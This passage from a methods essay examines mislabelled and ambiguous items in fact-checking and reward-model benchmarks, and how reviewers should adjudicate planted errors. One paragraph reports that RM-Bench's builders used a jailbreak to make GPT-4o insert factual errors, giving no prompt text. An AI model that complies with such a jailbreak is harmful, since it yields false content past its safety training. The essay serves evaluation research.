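2. GPT-4o mini read the models' reasoning under three separate prompts. These asked whether the reasoning covered the whole statement, whether it led to the verdict given, and whether each step was sound. An item stayed in only if the reasoning passed all three.

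This left 344 items. Two of the researchers read each one along with the model's reasoning, and judged whether the reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable. If neither saw anything to debate, the item counted as mislabelled when both thought the reasoning correct, and as a model error when both thought it wrong. The rest counted as ambiguous.

| Verdict | Items | Share of the 344 | Share of all 1,749 |
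|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | 117 | 34% | 6.7% |
| Ambiguous | 159 | 46% | 9.1% |
| Model error | 68 | 20% | 3.9% |

When a model gave plausible reasons for rejecting a label, it was clearly wrong only one time in five. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) reports a similar result for a detector of misbehaviour by AI systems. The detector's developers read 311 items from 24 benchmarks and attributed 79 to detector errors, 89 to clear label defects and 46 to questions of interpretation. Most of the rest were borderline cases of what the benchmark was meant to measure. Developers who audit their own tool have a motive to blame the labels, but Seo and colleagues had less reason to do so and found much the same.

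The line between mislabelled and ambiguous is less certain. The two annotators initially agreed on only 52.4% of the items. They rechecked 171 items to separate mistakes from real disagreements, but an item still counted as ambiguous if one annotator remained in doubt. Both had read a model's argument against the label before judging, which may have persuaded them. The 6.7% figure doesn't apply to the original benchmarks, because the filter for vague statements had already removed about 42% of the items.

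### Four kinds of ambiguity

Seo and colleagues sorted the 159 ambiguous items by the main source of doubt.

| Kind | Share | The document | The statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual | 37.7% | Describes a fashion photographer called Richardson | Names him as Terry Richardson |
| Linguistic | 29.6% | Quotes a betting company calling its tweet a joke and saying it meant no offence | The company apologised |
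| Knowledge | 20.1% | Lists the phonetic symbol ɲ among a language's consonants | The language has the Spanish ñ |
| Numerical | 10.1% | Gives the average American man's weight as 197.9 pounds | The weight is around 198 pounds |

The remaining 2.5% fit none of these. Many readers would accept the statement about weight, since "around" allows for rounding. The statement about the betting company is harder to judge, because some people would call the company's words an apology and others an excuse. An editing model that has to plant an error could easily produce either statement, and a checker that looks only for a difference from the source would count both as errors.

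### Why more of the unsupported labels failed

Cleaning reduced the number of items labelled unsupported from 869 to 693 and raised the number labelled supported from 872 to 897. (The starting totals are slightly too low, since the figures for the 14 benchmarks add up to 873 and 876.) At least 176 of the unsupported items, or a fifth, must therefore have been mislabelled or ambiguous, which leaves at most 100 such items, or 11%, among those labelled supported.

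The supported half grew even though it also lost its ambiguous items, so at least about 70 of the 117 corrections must have changed "unsupported" to "supported". These 70 mislabelled negatives make up about 8% of the unsupported half.

One likely reason is that "unsupported" is harder to verify than "supported". An annotator can confirm that a document supports a statement by finding one passage, but has to read the whole document to be sure that no passage supports it. A reviewer of planted errors has the same difficulty when an edited claim contradicts nothing nearby and might be true.

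The audit's design probably exaggerates the difference, though. The prompt told the four models that the document only had to strongly imply the statement, so they would tend to answer "supported" and challenge "unsupported" labels. If a lenient model agrees with a false "supported" label, nobody rereads the item. The instructions had a large effect on the ambiguous items. With this prompt, o1 called more than 80% of the contextual, linguistic and knowledge items supported, but only 53% to 60% with nine worked examples and a stricter instruction. Some of the "unsupported" labels may also have been right under a stricter rule that the original annotators followed.

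### The fall of MiniCheck

Seo and colleagues called the cleaned set ClearFacts and put the ambiguous items in a separate set, GrayFacts. They then ranked nine models before and after cleaning, leaving out the four that had helped to find the errors. They scored the models by macro F1, which is F1 averaged over the two labels.

| Model | Before cleaning | ClearFacts | GrayFacts, original labels |
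|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 |

MiniCheck, a small model trained specially for fact-checking, led o1 by less than a point before cleaning and trailed it by more than four points afterward. No other model moved by more than one place in the ranking. The last column shows that MiniCheck matched the original labels of the ambiguous items better than any other model did, which suggests why it did so well before Seo and colleagues removed those items.

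Whether MiniCheck deserved that advantage depends on how strict a checker should be. It called 56% of the ambiguous items supported, far fewer than o1 did, and a newspaper that wants every claim spelled out in the source might prefer that strictness. The audit also somewhat favoured the general-purpose models. A label could change only if one of four such models had disputed it, and rechecking only disputed labels favours the models that raised the disputes. MiniCheck's objections did not trigger a check. Models related to those four, such as o1, stayed in the ranking.

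### Items that stronger models "fail"

Land and Bikel looked for bad labels using only the answers that models chose, not their reasoning. They collected the choices of 114 models on 20,986 items from seven benchmarks, four of which test graders and reward models.

The idea is that stronger models should agree with a correct label more often than weaker ones. Suppose an item has two answers, and weak models pick the labelled one half the time by guessing. If strong models pick it 80% of the time, the item is hard but the label is probably right. If strong models pick it only 10% of the time, the label is suspect. Land and Bikel turned this into a procedure:

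1. They removed 137 items on which the commonest verdict was a tie or invalid, and 1,685 on which every model except the reward models gave the same answer.
2. They estimated each model's ability, θ, from 16,300 items on which better models clearly agreed with the label more often.
3. For each of the 19,164 items left after the first step, they modelled the chance that a model agrees with the label as P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)). Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, b is the item's difficulty and a is the steepness of the curve. A very weak model agrees with probability c and a very strong one with probability d.
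4. They fitted this curve twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. If the curve with d = 0 explained the responses better, they flagged the item.

The auditors flagged 874 items and ranked them by how much better the second curve fitted. Of the top 200, 95% were mislabelled, not counting subjective items, where both answers are acceptable. Across all 874, 81% were either mislabelled or subjective.

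Much of this precision came from counting how many of the ten best models rejected each item's label. Ranking items by that count alone gave 91.5% precision in the top 200. However, the procedure needs many models. With 15 models instead of 114, precision in the top 100 fell from 98% to 85%.

The method also missed roughly four in ten of the mislabelled or subjective items. It left about 18,300 items unflagged, and about 3% of these, or about 550, were mislabelled or subjective. The flagged set contained about 710 such items.

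All these figures depend on reference labels from GPT-5.4, which read up to three models' arguments for each side before choosing a label. Land and Bikel reviewed the most strongly flagged items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld the benchmark's label when "subjective" would have been fairer. In one case, the answer had to contain at least ten palindromes, and GPT-5.4 seems to have relied on other models' miscounts. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models barely changed the ranking of suspect items, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that GPT-5.4 shares with the other strong models. The 95% therefore measures how often one strong model agreed with the others, which is weaker evidence than independent experts' judgments.

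### Labels that come from how an item was built

Many of the bad labels came from labeling answers by what the builder had asked for. A builder who asks for one good answer and one flawed answer decides the labels in advance, and may not notice when the flawed one turns out better.

*RM-Bench* is the clearest case. To build its chat questions, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o write good answers, then used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's safety training, to make it insert factual errors. People checked both versions and kept only 183 of 519 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer in plainer and shorter styles. In the "hard" comparisons, the correct answer has the plainer or shorter style, to test whether a reward model prefers good presentation to the truth. The shortest correct chat answers average 40 tokens, compared with 489 for the longest flawed ones.

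Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the hard chat pairs, compared with about 5% of all items. In many of these pairs, the short answer was too short to be useful. One question asks for the Timsort sorting algorithm in the programming language Lean 4. The "correct" answer describes the algorithm in one sentence and contains no code, while the "flawed" one contains an attempt at a program. Another question asks how to make escargot, and the benchmark labels a one-sentence summary as correct and the full recipe as flawed.

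In other pairs, the planted error is missing. Two short answers to the Timsort question differ only in whether they describe merging the sorted pieces as "a merge sort-like approach" or "a divide-and-conquer approach". Merge sort is a divide-and-conquer method, so neither description is wrong. Either GPT-4o never planted an error or it removed the error when it shortened the answer. A builder who rewrites an answer after checking it should check the new version too.

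Some of the planted errors are real but minor. For a question about the Indonesian dish opor ayam, the edit changes "curry" to "soup". Land and Bikel call this pair of answers subjective, because the answer that says "soup" also has the more authentic recipe.

These faults repeat because each answer is written in three styles, which gives nine comparisons per question. In one maths question, the answer labelled correct miscopies a fraction in its first line but still reaches the right result, and the same error appears in four items. Nine comparisons from one question are therefore much weaker evidence than nine comparisons from separate questions.

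The bad labels don't overturn RM-Bench's main finding. Liu and colleagues report that one of the best reward models of the time scored 46.6% on the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the hard pairs in chat, 12% in code, 3% in maths and 5% in safety, an average of 13%. Even if every flagged label were bad and the model had been marked wrong on every one, its score on the rest would be about 54%, still close to guessing.

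Other construction rules also let mislabeled items through. For one part of RewardBench 2, another test for reward models, the builders instructed GPT-4o to write answers with subtle factual errors and kept an item only if two model judges agreed on the labels. Land and Bikel still flagged 10% of these items, and judged about half of the 20 most suspect ones to be mislabeled. In one, the user asks for a description of a frozen Venus. The answer labeled correct objects that Venus is hot, while one labeled flawed mentions the heat and then describes the frozen planet as requested.

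In one subset of the original RewardBench, the bad answer was written for a similar but different question. In one example, a user asks why 3D prints come off the printing surface too early. The answer labelled bad seems to have been written for a question about warping, but warping is a common cause of this problem, and that answer gives more useful advice than the vague one labelled good.

Land and Bikel also read 27 items on which every model except the reward models had rejected the label. The first step of their procedure had removed these items. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and the other 5 to be subjective. Of the 27 items, 24 came from RM-Bench.

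Wrong labels can raise some models' scores more than others'. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the labels that Land and Bikel identified as wrong, while other reward models agreed with 38%. If 4% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, that difference adds 1.6 points to the model's score. Its training data may have included the benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it towards the benchmark, but we can't tell which from the responses alone.

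### Questions that don't fit the rest of the test

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, compared questions with one another instead of fitting a curve to each. If a benchmark measures one ability, models that answer one question correctly should also tend to do better on the others, so a question that correlates negatively with the rest is suspicious. Truong and colleagues ranked the questions in nine benchmarks this way, and reviewers, mostly subject specialists, read the 50 most suspicious in each. The reviewers confirmed flaws in 84% of the 50 on the benchmark where the method worked best.

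Some of the flaws were in the automatic scoring. One scoring program for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". When Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, about 30 were found to be invalid, and nearly all of those had scoring faults. Other questions lacked context, such as medical questions about the "second most common" of something with no country or year given.

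The assumption that a benchmark's questions all test a single ability can fail. A sound question that tests an unusual skill may correlate poorly with the others, so a low correlation is only a reason to check the question. Truong and colleagues also found that none of their three statistics caught every bad question in GSM8K. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

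The largest change in ranking also occurred on GSM8K. An earlier team had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from bottom before the revision and second from top afterwards. Strong models answer nearly all of GSM8K correctly, so a few bad questions can decide their order. Similarly, label errors made up most of a very good grader's misses in the 2,000-item example.

### Errors that no model disputes

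In these audits, people never check a label that every model accepts. Seo and colleagues left 1,405 items unread, including about 350 on which a model had disagreed with the label but its reasoning had failed GPT-4o mini's checks. Land and Bikel set aside more than 1,600 items because every model except the reward models had agreed with the label. Most of those labels are surely right, but models that shared a popular misconception would also agree with a wrong label.

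*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) audited image benchmarks and found that two model judges missed about a third of the wrong labels that a human annotator identified. They missed almost all such labels in ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be difficult. Correcting only the ImageNet-A labels that the judges had caught changed the best model's accuracy by 0.4 points and left the ranking almost unchanged. A developer who saw only that result might have concluded that the labels were fine.

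Checking a random sample of unflagged items can show how much an audit has missed. Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) did this in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* when they searched for answers that had the top helpfulness rating but shared a fault with a similar, low-rated answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed the contradiction in 18 of 70 flagged pairs and in 4 of 70 random unflagged pairs (nearly 6%), so their filter helped but missed some contradictions. Any faults that Gemini can't detect are missing from both counts.

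Seo and colleagues could have had people read 100 of their 1,405 unread items. At their rate of about four minutes per item, this would have taken each annotator less than seven hours. If the annotators had found no bad labels, the upper limit on the share of unread items with bad labels would have been about 3%, or 42 mislabelled items on top of the 117.

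## Adjudication: who decides, what they see, and what becomes of split verdicts

Seo and colleagues' annotators might have classified some of the 344 items differently if they had not first read a model's argument against each label. Anyone who has people check a suite of flawed answers must decide what the reviewers see, what they have to write down and how to treat their disagreements. Experiments support a few of these decisions, but the case for the rest is mostly reasoning.

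### Whether to show reviewers the edit

Reviewers usually miss errors they have to find for themselves. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections section by section, as did GPT-5. Where the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5, new reviewers read the comments from both and decided. Measured against the final labels, an individual annotator had caught only about a fifth of the errors. A developer who relied on blind review alone would therefore discard many flawed answers because reviewers had wrongly judged them acceptable.

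Highlighting the edit solves this problem but hints at the verdict. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) notes that people who label images tend to confirm a proposed label, and describes a correction that scales down that label's probability. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), crowdworkers on a deliberately ambiguous task moved towards a language model's suggestions. The paper leaves open whether experts would be less easily swayed. Some of Cecil and Freedman's medical experts first saw no error in a section and changed their minds after reading the comments. The comments may have pointed out errors the experts had missed, or persuaded them of errors that weren't there.

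Adjudication can greatly change a grader's measured accuracy. When Cecil and Freedman used only the sections on which the first annotators were unanimous, 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct, compared with 90% when they added the medical experts' decisions. Most of that change probably comes from errors that the first annotators missed, but the experts had read GPT-5's arguments, so 90% may be too high.

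Models acting as reviewers have a similar weakness. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), accuracy on 219 items fell from 76.3% to 68.5% when the accompanying information included a wrong earlier label, and agreement with that label rose from 11.4% to 18.7%. The layout of the information also changed, so the label may not explain the whole drop.

A sensible compromise is to ask the reviewer twice. The reviewer first judges the answer in a batch that includes unedited answers, without knowing which is which. The developer then reveals the edit, asks again, and keeps both verdicts. The first verdict shows how easy the error is to notice, and the second is better evidence of whether it is an error. Unedited answers have no edit to highlight, so the second step needs harmless edits, such as paraphrases, as controls. If a reviewer calls 5 of 20 highlighted paraphrases flawed, the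 developer should put less trust in that reviewer's other verdicts. Reviewers also shouldn't be told what share of the answers is supposed to be wrong, since a similar warning may have shifted one clinician's verdicts in FindTheFlaws.

The two-step design is based on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The studies above show that suggestions influence people and models, but they don't compare blind and highlighted review of the same planted errors.

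### Whether to require a source

An engineer can support a verdict on code with a failing test, and the nearest equivalent for prose is a citation. Cecil and Freedman used two kinds of adjudicator, which allows a rough comparison. Medical experts relied on their training, while fact-checkers had to find published evidence. Pairs of medical experts agreed on 81% of 114 sections, and pairs of fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203.

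The fact-checkers, who had to look things up, agreed with each other less often than the medical experts did, but chance alone would produce a gap. The medical experts called about 89% of these sections wrong, and two people voting at random at that rate would agree 80% of the time. For the fact-checkers, who called 74% wrong, the figure is 62%. Neither group agreed much more often than chance would predict, and the two groups' pairs reviewed different sections, so the comparison doesn't show whether requiring evidence helps or harms agreement.

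The choice of adjudicator affected the labels. Of the errors that individual annotators had flagged, 87% were real according to the medical experts and 75% according to the fact-checkers. Cecil and Freedman suggest that the annotators' comments may have swayed the experts more, or that the experts recognised clinical subtleties that the fact-checkers missed. The main argument for requiring a source is that a third person can check a citation, unlike an impression.

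A developer who asks reviewers to cite a source should ask for one with either verdict. If only "flawed" requires a citation, a tired reviewer has a reason to choose "acceptable". *Bias in the Loop* (2025) proposes this hypothesis for people who correct suggested labels, and cites survey research in which respondents learned to avoid answers that led to more questions. Python650's reviewers had to supply tests with either verdict. A reviewer of the blood-pressure edit could likewise cite the American guideline to reject 135/85 or the British one to accept it.

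### Whether to ask separate questions

Reviewers who agree on the facts can still reach different verdicts if the form has only one box. This happened with Farrow and colleagues' clinicians over the invented hair-transplant study.

Cecil and Freedman's recheck of MedExpert, an existing set of chatbot answers about pregnancy and mental health, shows that recording a single verdict can also make a sound label look wrong. GPT-5 flagged sections that the original annotators had left unmarked, and medical experts confirmed an error in 78% of them. Some of these errors could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test of the fluid around the fetus. Another was about whether the test involves stirrups. MedExpert's annotators were looking for errors that could cause clinical harm, so they may have noticed this one and rightly left it unmarked. Separate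 answers to "is it false?" and "could it harm the patient?" would have shown which errors they missed. Someone with the rubric but no medical training can answer a third question, "does a criterion penalise it?"

Cecil and Freedman did ask about severity, and their experts called the error major in 35% of initial judgements. In another 12%, they said they needed to do more research first. A form without that option would have forced them to guess. The studies don't test whether asking separate questions raises agreement, but even if it doesn't, the developer learns what the reviewers disagree about.

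### How to settle a split

Discussion is good at removing accidental disagreements. In *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators of online comments reviewed and classified their disagreements. They had first given identical answers for between 34% and 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected mistakes and identified differing answers that were both right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining differences came from readings that each side recognised as valid. However, a reviewer may give in to a more confident colleague, so the developer should save the votes cast before the discussion.

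A third expert who doesn't know how the first two voted avoids this pressure. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), a study of automated content writing, used a third reviewer who saw neither the earlier human scores nor the model's, and it reported the first two reviewers' agreement separately. The third reviewer should also be free to reject both verdicts. In *Peerify* (2026), two models labelled 800 claims from peer reviews, and a person settled their disagreements, deciding in about one in ten that neither model was right. With planted errors, this could happen when one reviewer prefers the seed answer, another prefers the edit, and both answers are wrong.

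Majority voting is easy but conceals disagreement. Three reviewers choosing between two verdicts always produce a majority. If half of all experts would accept the answer, a second panel would reverse the first panel's verdict half the time.

The outcome also depends on who gets a vote. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) rechecked news summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the benchmark's label did not all agree. Two of the researchers judged each summary after seeing the label and both models' reasons. They agreed on 88% of 41 items from one benchmark and 83% of 100 from another, then discussed the rest. If they still disagreed, they took a majority of five votes: their own two, the two models' and the original label. When the researchers are split and the models agree, the models' verdict therefore wins with at least three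 votes.

Atasoy and colleagues then measured the same two models against the new labels, and accuracy rose by 2.3 to 8.5 percentage points. Much of this gain may come from real corrections. When both models disagreed with the original label, the researchers agreed with the models on 71% of items in one benchmark and 87% in the other. But the researchers had read the models' reasons first, and they rechecked only disagreements, which inflates accuracy, as the FDA warns. A developer should at least keep the grader under test, and any model related to it, out of the vote.

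### Letting reviewers mark both verdicts

These procedures mostly assume that each reviewer has one verdict. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, study cases where a reviewer would defend more than one, which they call rating indeterminacy. A forced-choice question makes the reviewer pick one verdict, while a response-set question lets the reviewer mark every verdict that could reasonably apply, whether "flawed", "acceptable" or both.

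Suppose 50% of reviewers would mark only "flawed", 20% only "acceptable" and 30% both. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, the vote is 65% to 35% for "flawed". The vote would be the same if 65% would mark only "flawed" and 35% only "acceptable". Yet "acceptable" is defensible to 50% of reviewers in the first case and 35% in the second. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced-choice votes can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions say what to do when both verdicts apply. The instructions could, for example, reserve a "maybe" option for that situation.

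Forced choice can also favour the wrong grader. Suppose people regard 70 of 100 answers as clear and would accept either verdict on the other 30, but call those 30 flawed when forced to choose. Grader C is right about all 70 clear answers and would also accept either verdict on the 30, but calls them acceptable when forced, so it agrees with people on 70 answers. Grader D gets 20 of the clear answers wrong but calls the 30 flawed, so it agrees on 80, and a developer who relies on forced choice will pick it over C.

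Guerdan and colleagues tested how often this kind of thing happens:

1. They assembled 11 rating tasks, on properties such as toxicity, fluency and factual consistency, with at least three human ratings per item.
2. They put every item to commercial models in both forms, ten times each.
3. The human ratings were all forced-choice, so they simulated the missing response sets. A parameter, β, gives the chance that a person who chose the negative option, such as "inconsistent", would also have accepted the positive one. They varied β over the range they had measured in the models.
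4. For each way of measuring agreement with people, they picked the model that scored best. They then checked how well it did two practical jobs, which were deciding what to filter out and estimating how common a property is.

In the final version of the study, which covers nine models, graders selected by forced-choice agreement were up to 31% worse than those selected by response sets. In an earlier version with eight models, for example, forced choice ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first for judging toxicity and Mistral Small seventh, but Claude's filtering decisions were 30% less consistent with people's than Mistral's were.

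This happened because models resolve doubtful cases differently from people and from each other. For the fluency of summaries, β ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across three models. For each option, the best measure based on response sets compares the share of people who would include it with the share of the model's repeated answers that include it. The best forced-choice measure, which compares the full distribution of votes rather than only the winner, did almost as well until β for people reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Developers who already have forced-choice votes can still use them, because a conversion estimated from 100 ratings collected in both forms worked nearly as well as the exact conversion.

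The 31% is a worst case that depends on simulated human answers and assumes β is the same for every item in a task. A wrong dosage is probably less open to interpretation than toxicity. Still, a third option is easy to add to the form, and it lets a developer distinguish two reviewers who are certain of opposite verdicts from two who both think the answer could go either way. The "borderline" label in SummEdits served much the same purpose.

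### Discard, force or keep

Once the developer knows which items are disputed, there are three ways to treat them.

The strongest reason to discard items with split verdicts is that a test needs reliably correct labels. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) asks whether "Ed ate a burrito" implies "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would say no, but some pedants and officials have argued yes. If a benchmark contains many such items, a model can gain points by learning which way the annotators usually lean. *HateCheck* (2020), a test for hate-speech detectors, had five annotators label each of 3,901 cases and dropped the 22 on which fewer than four confirmed the intended label. It also dropped every other case built from the same templates, bringing the total to 173, to keep its coverage of targeted groups even. Discarding can remove many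 items, however. *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of exam questions in Urdu, lost about 1,600 of its 17,565 candidate questions to disagreement over the answer.

Forcing a label makes sense when the grader will have to score disputed answers. A grader that supplies a training reward can't abstain, and the developer may have a clear preference about doubtful cases. The developer of a medical system, for example, could decide that an answer counts as flawed if any one of three doctors calls it dangerous. Such a label isn't misleading as long as the suite describes it as a policy. Guerdan and colleagues likewise want the people who use a grader to decide how to resolve doubtful cases, because someone filtering harmful content may want a stricter rule than someone measuring how common it is.

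Keeping the full split of reviewers' votes preserves the most information. If 60% of experts object to an answer, a grader that puts the chance of an error at 60% is arguably better than one that puts it at 100%. But estimating that share precisely for a single answer takes many reviewers, which is expensive. When three of five reviewers object, the 95% interval for the share of all experts who would object runs from about 15% to 95%. The split is therefore more useful for averages over many items than for scoring any one of them.

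A developer can also combine these treatments. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, a senior reviewer examined 57 items whose labels conflicted between two stages of checking. The reviewer removed 21 that failed to target the intended risk, and flagged and kept the other 36, whose questions were sound but fitted more than one category.

### Whether discarding disputes makes the suite too easy

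Critics can object that the disputed items are often the subtle ones that the suite was built to test. Some evidence supports this. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that filtering a test with stronger models to make it harder also selected items on which human annotators agreed less. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that classifiers of offensive language did far worse on test items with low agreement, and warned that leaving such items out could make systems look good because the test lacks challenging examples.

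A low score on disputed items doesn't show that they are good tests, because their labels are less reliable and even a perfect classifier would score lower on them. For example, a grader that accepts the British home blood pressure target of 135/85 hasn't missed a subtle error.

The objection is stronger when applied to the mix of items that remain. Suppose a suite has 100 blatant errors and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers dispute 2 of the blatant and 30 of the subtle. A grader flags 98% of blatant errors and 70% of subtle ones, whether disputed or not. It scores 84% on the full suite and 86% after the developer discards the disputed items, although it is no better at finding errors of either kind. The developer can avoid this by reporting scores for blatant and subtle errors separately, or by writing new subtle errors until enough survive review. The developer can also repair many disputed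 items by adding a fact to the question, such as the patient's country, and publish the rest as a separate set for others to study.

### An example with 200 planted errors

Suppose a developer plants 200 errors and has experts adjudicate all of them without seeing the grader's verdicts.

| Result of adjudication | Answers | Grader flags | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 170 | 156 | 91.8% |
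| Acceptable | 18 | 3 | 16.7% |
| Disputed | 12 | 5 | 41.7% |
| All | 200 | 164 | 82.0% |

The original labels give a detection rate of 82%, but the grader catches 91.8% of the settled flaws. Depending on how the 12 disputed answers are resolved, that rate could fall to 88.1% or rise to 92.0%. It is lowest (156/177) if the seven disputed answers that the grader passed are flawed and the five it flagged are acceptable, and highest (161/175) if the reverse is true. Treating all 12 as flawed gives 88.5%, and treating all 12 as acceptable gives 91.8%, so those two calculations alone would slightly understate the range.

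This range reflects the uncertainty left by unsettled labels, whereas a confidence interval reflects sampling error. Choi and colleagues make the same distinction for answers that nobody has checked. With 170 settled flaws, the 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 95%. Planting more errors would narrow that interval, while better adjudication would narrow the range.

One grader can be better than another even when their bounds overlap. Suppose a second grader flags 158 of the settled flaws and three of the disputed answers, and the first grader also flags those three. The second grader's bounds are 88.3% to 93.1%, which overlap almost entirely with the first grader's. But any decision about a disputed answer applies to both graders, so the first can gain at most two flaws on the second. That would only make them equal, so the second grader detects at least as many flaws however the disputes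 are settled.

The 18 acceptable answers are worth keeping because failed edits like these are the right controls for the correction formula. The grader flagged 17% of them, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 41%. The developer should report this rate separately from the rate on unedited answers. The 17% figure is meaningful only because the experts reviewed every item, not just the ones the grader did not flag.

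A published suite should give readers enough to redo these calculations:

- the share of planted errors that reviewers rejected as acceptable (here 9%) and the share still disputed (6%)
- agreement before any discussion, for each type of error, since an average can hide a type on which reviewers rarely agree
- the grader's results with and without the disputed items, including the bounds
- each reviewer's original votes, and what the reviewers saw when they cast them

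*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents falsely accused of error, adds two good practices. It groups disagreements by cause and requires reviewers to relabel the affected sample whenever a scoring rule changes.

### Estimating accuracy from several imperfect labels

Developers with several imperfect labels for each answer but no adjudicated ones can still estimate each labeller's accuracy, because labellers who are usually right will usually agree with each other.

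Estimating labellers' error rates from their votes alone requires at least three labellers. With two labellers and two possible verdicts, the votes supply three independent numbers, but there are five unknowns: the share of answers that are flawed, and each labeller's detection and false-alarm rates. With three labellers, there are seven independent numbers and seven unknowns.

The calculation is simple if each labeller is equally accurate on flawed and acceptable answers. Suppose labellers 1 and 2 agree on 86% of answers, 1 and 3 on 77%, and 2 and 3 on 74%. Doubling each rate and subtracting one gives 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. For each labeller, a is twice their accuracy minus one. If the labellers make mistakes independently, each of the three numbers is the product of the two labellers' values of a. For labeller 1, a² = 0.72 × 0.54 / 0.48 = 0.81, so a is 0.9 and the accuracy is 95%. The accuracies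 of labellers 2 and 3 are 90% and 80%. The square root could also be −0.9, giving labeller 1 an accuracy of 5%, so the developer has to assume that at least one labeller is right more often than wrong.

The same formula can mislead when labellers' mistakes are not independent. Suppose three labellers are each 90% accurate, but labellers 1 and 2 make exactly the same mistakes. They agree with each other on every answer and with labeller 3 on 82%, so the formula estimates their accuracy at 100% and labeller 3's at 82%. Similarly, two models that both know only the American blood-pressure target would appear perfect, and a labeller who also knew the British one would appear less accurate.

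Dawid and Skene's classic 1979 model assumes that labels are independent once the true answer is known. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) weakens this assumption, requiring independence only among items that are also alike in observed features, such as length, difficulty or a numerical representation of the text. Labellers may then share mistakes on long or difficult texts, as long as the features capture what makes those texts hard.

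Egami and Shin count a "flawed" vote as 1 and an "acceptable" vote as 0, then convert each vote to (vote − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate). The converted votes average 1 over flawed answers and 0 over acceptable ones. For a labeller who flags 90% of flawed answers and 10% of acceptable ones, a "flawed" vote becomes 1.125 and an "acceptable" vote becomes −0.125. The full method combines votes in pairs and threes, so that small errors in the estimated rates largely cancel.

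With more than three labellers, a developer can test whether the assumption fits the data. The method still fails if the labellers share a mistake that the features don't capture, and a common belief in an outdated guideline could easily be one. Methods that use a random sample of trusted labels make no assumption about the models' mistakes, and Egami and Shin regard the two approaches as complementary. Both assume that every answer has a true label. A model of this kind might assign the same 50% chance of being flawed to a disputed answer and to a clear error that half the labellers overlooked.

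If a developer has trusted labels, even weak judges can help. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) compared using the five most accurate judges with using all of them, after adjusting their combined votes to match known labels. On RewardBench 2, using all 174 judges instead of five cut the log loss, a penalty for confident mistakes, from 0.013 to 0.006. Weak judges' disagreements helped identify uncertain items, and a judge that is reliably wrong is informative once its votes are reversed. But the adjustment treated half of each benchmark's labels as the truth, and Land and Bikel found faulty labels in RewardBench 2. If a developer calibrates judges on a suite that hasn't been adjudicated, the panel's combined votes will reproduce the suite's mislabelled negatives.
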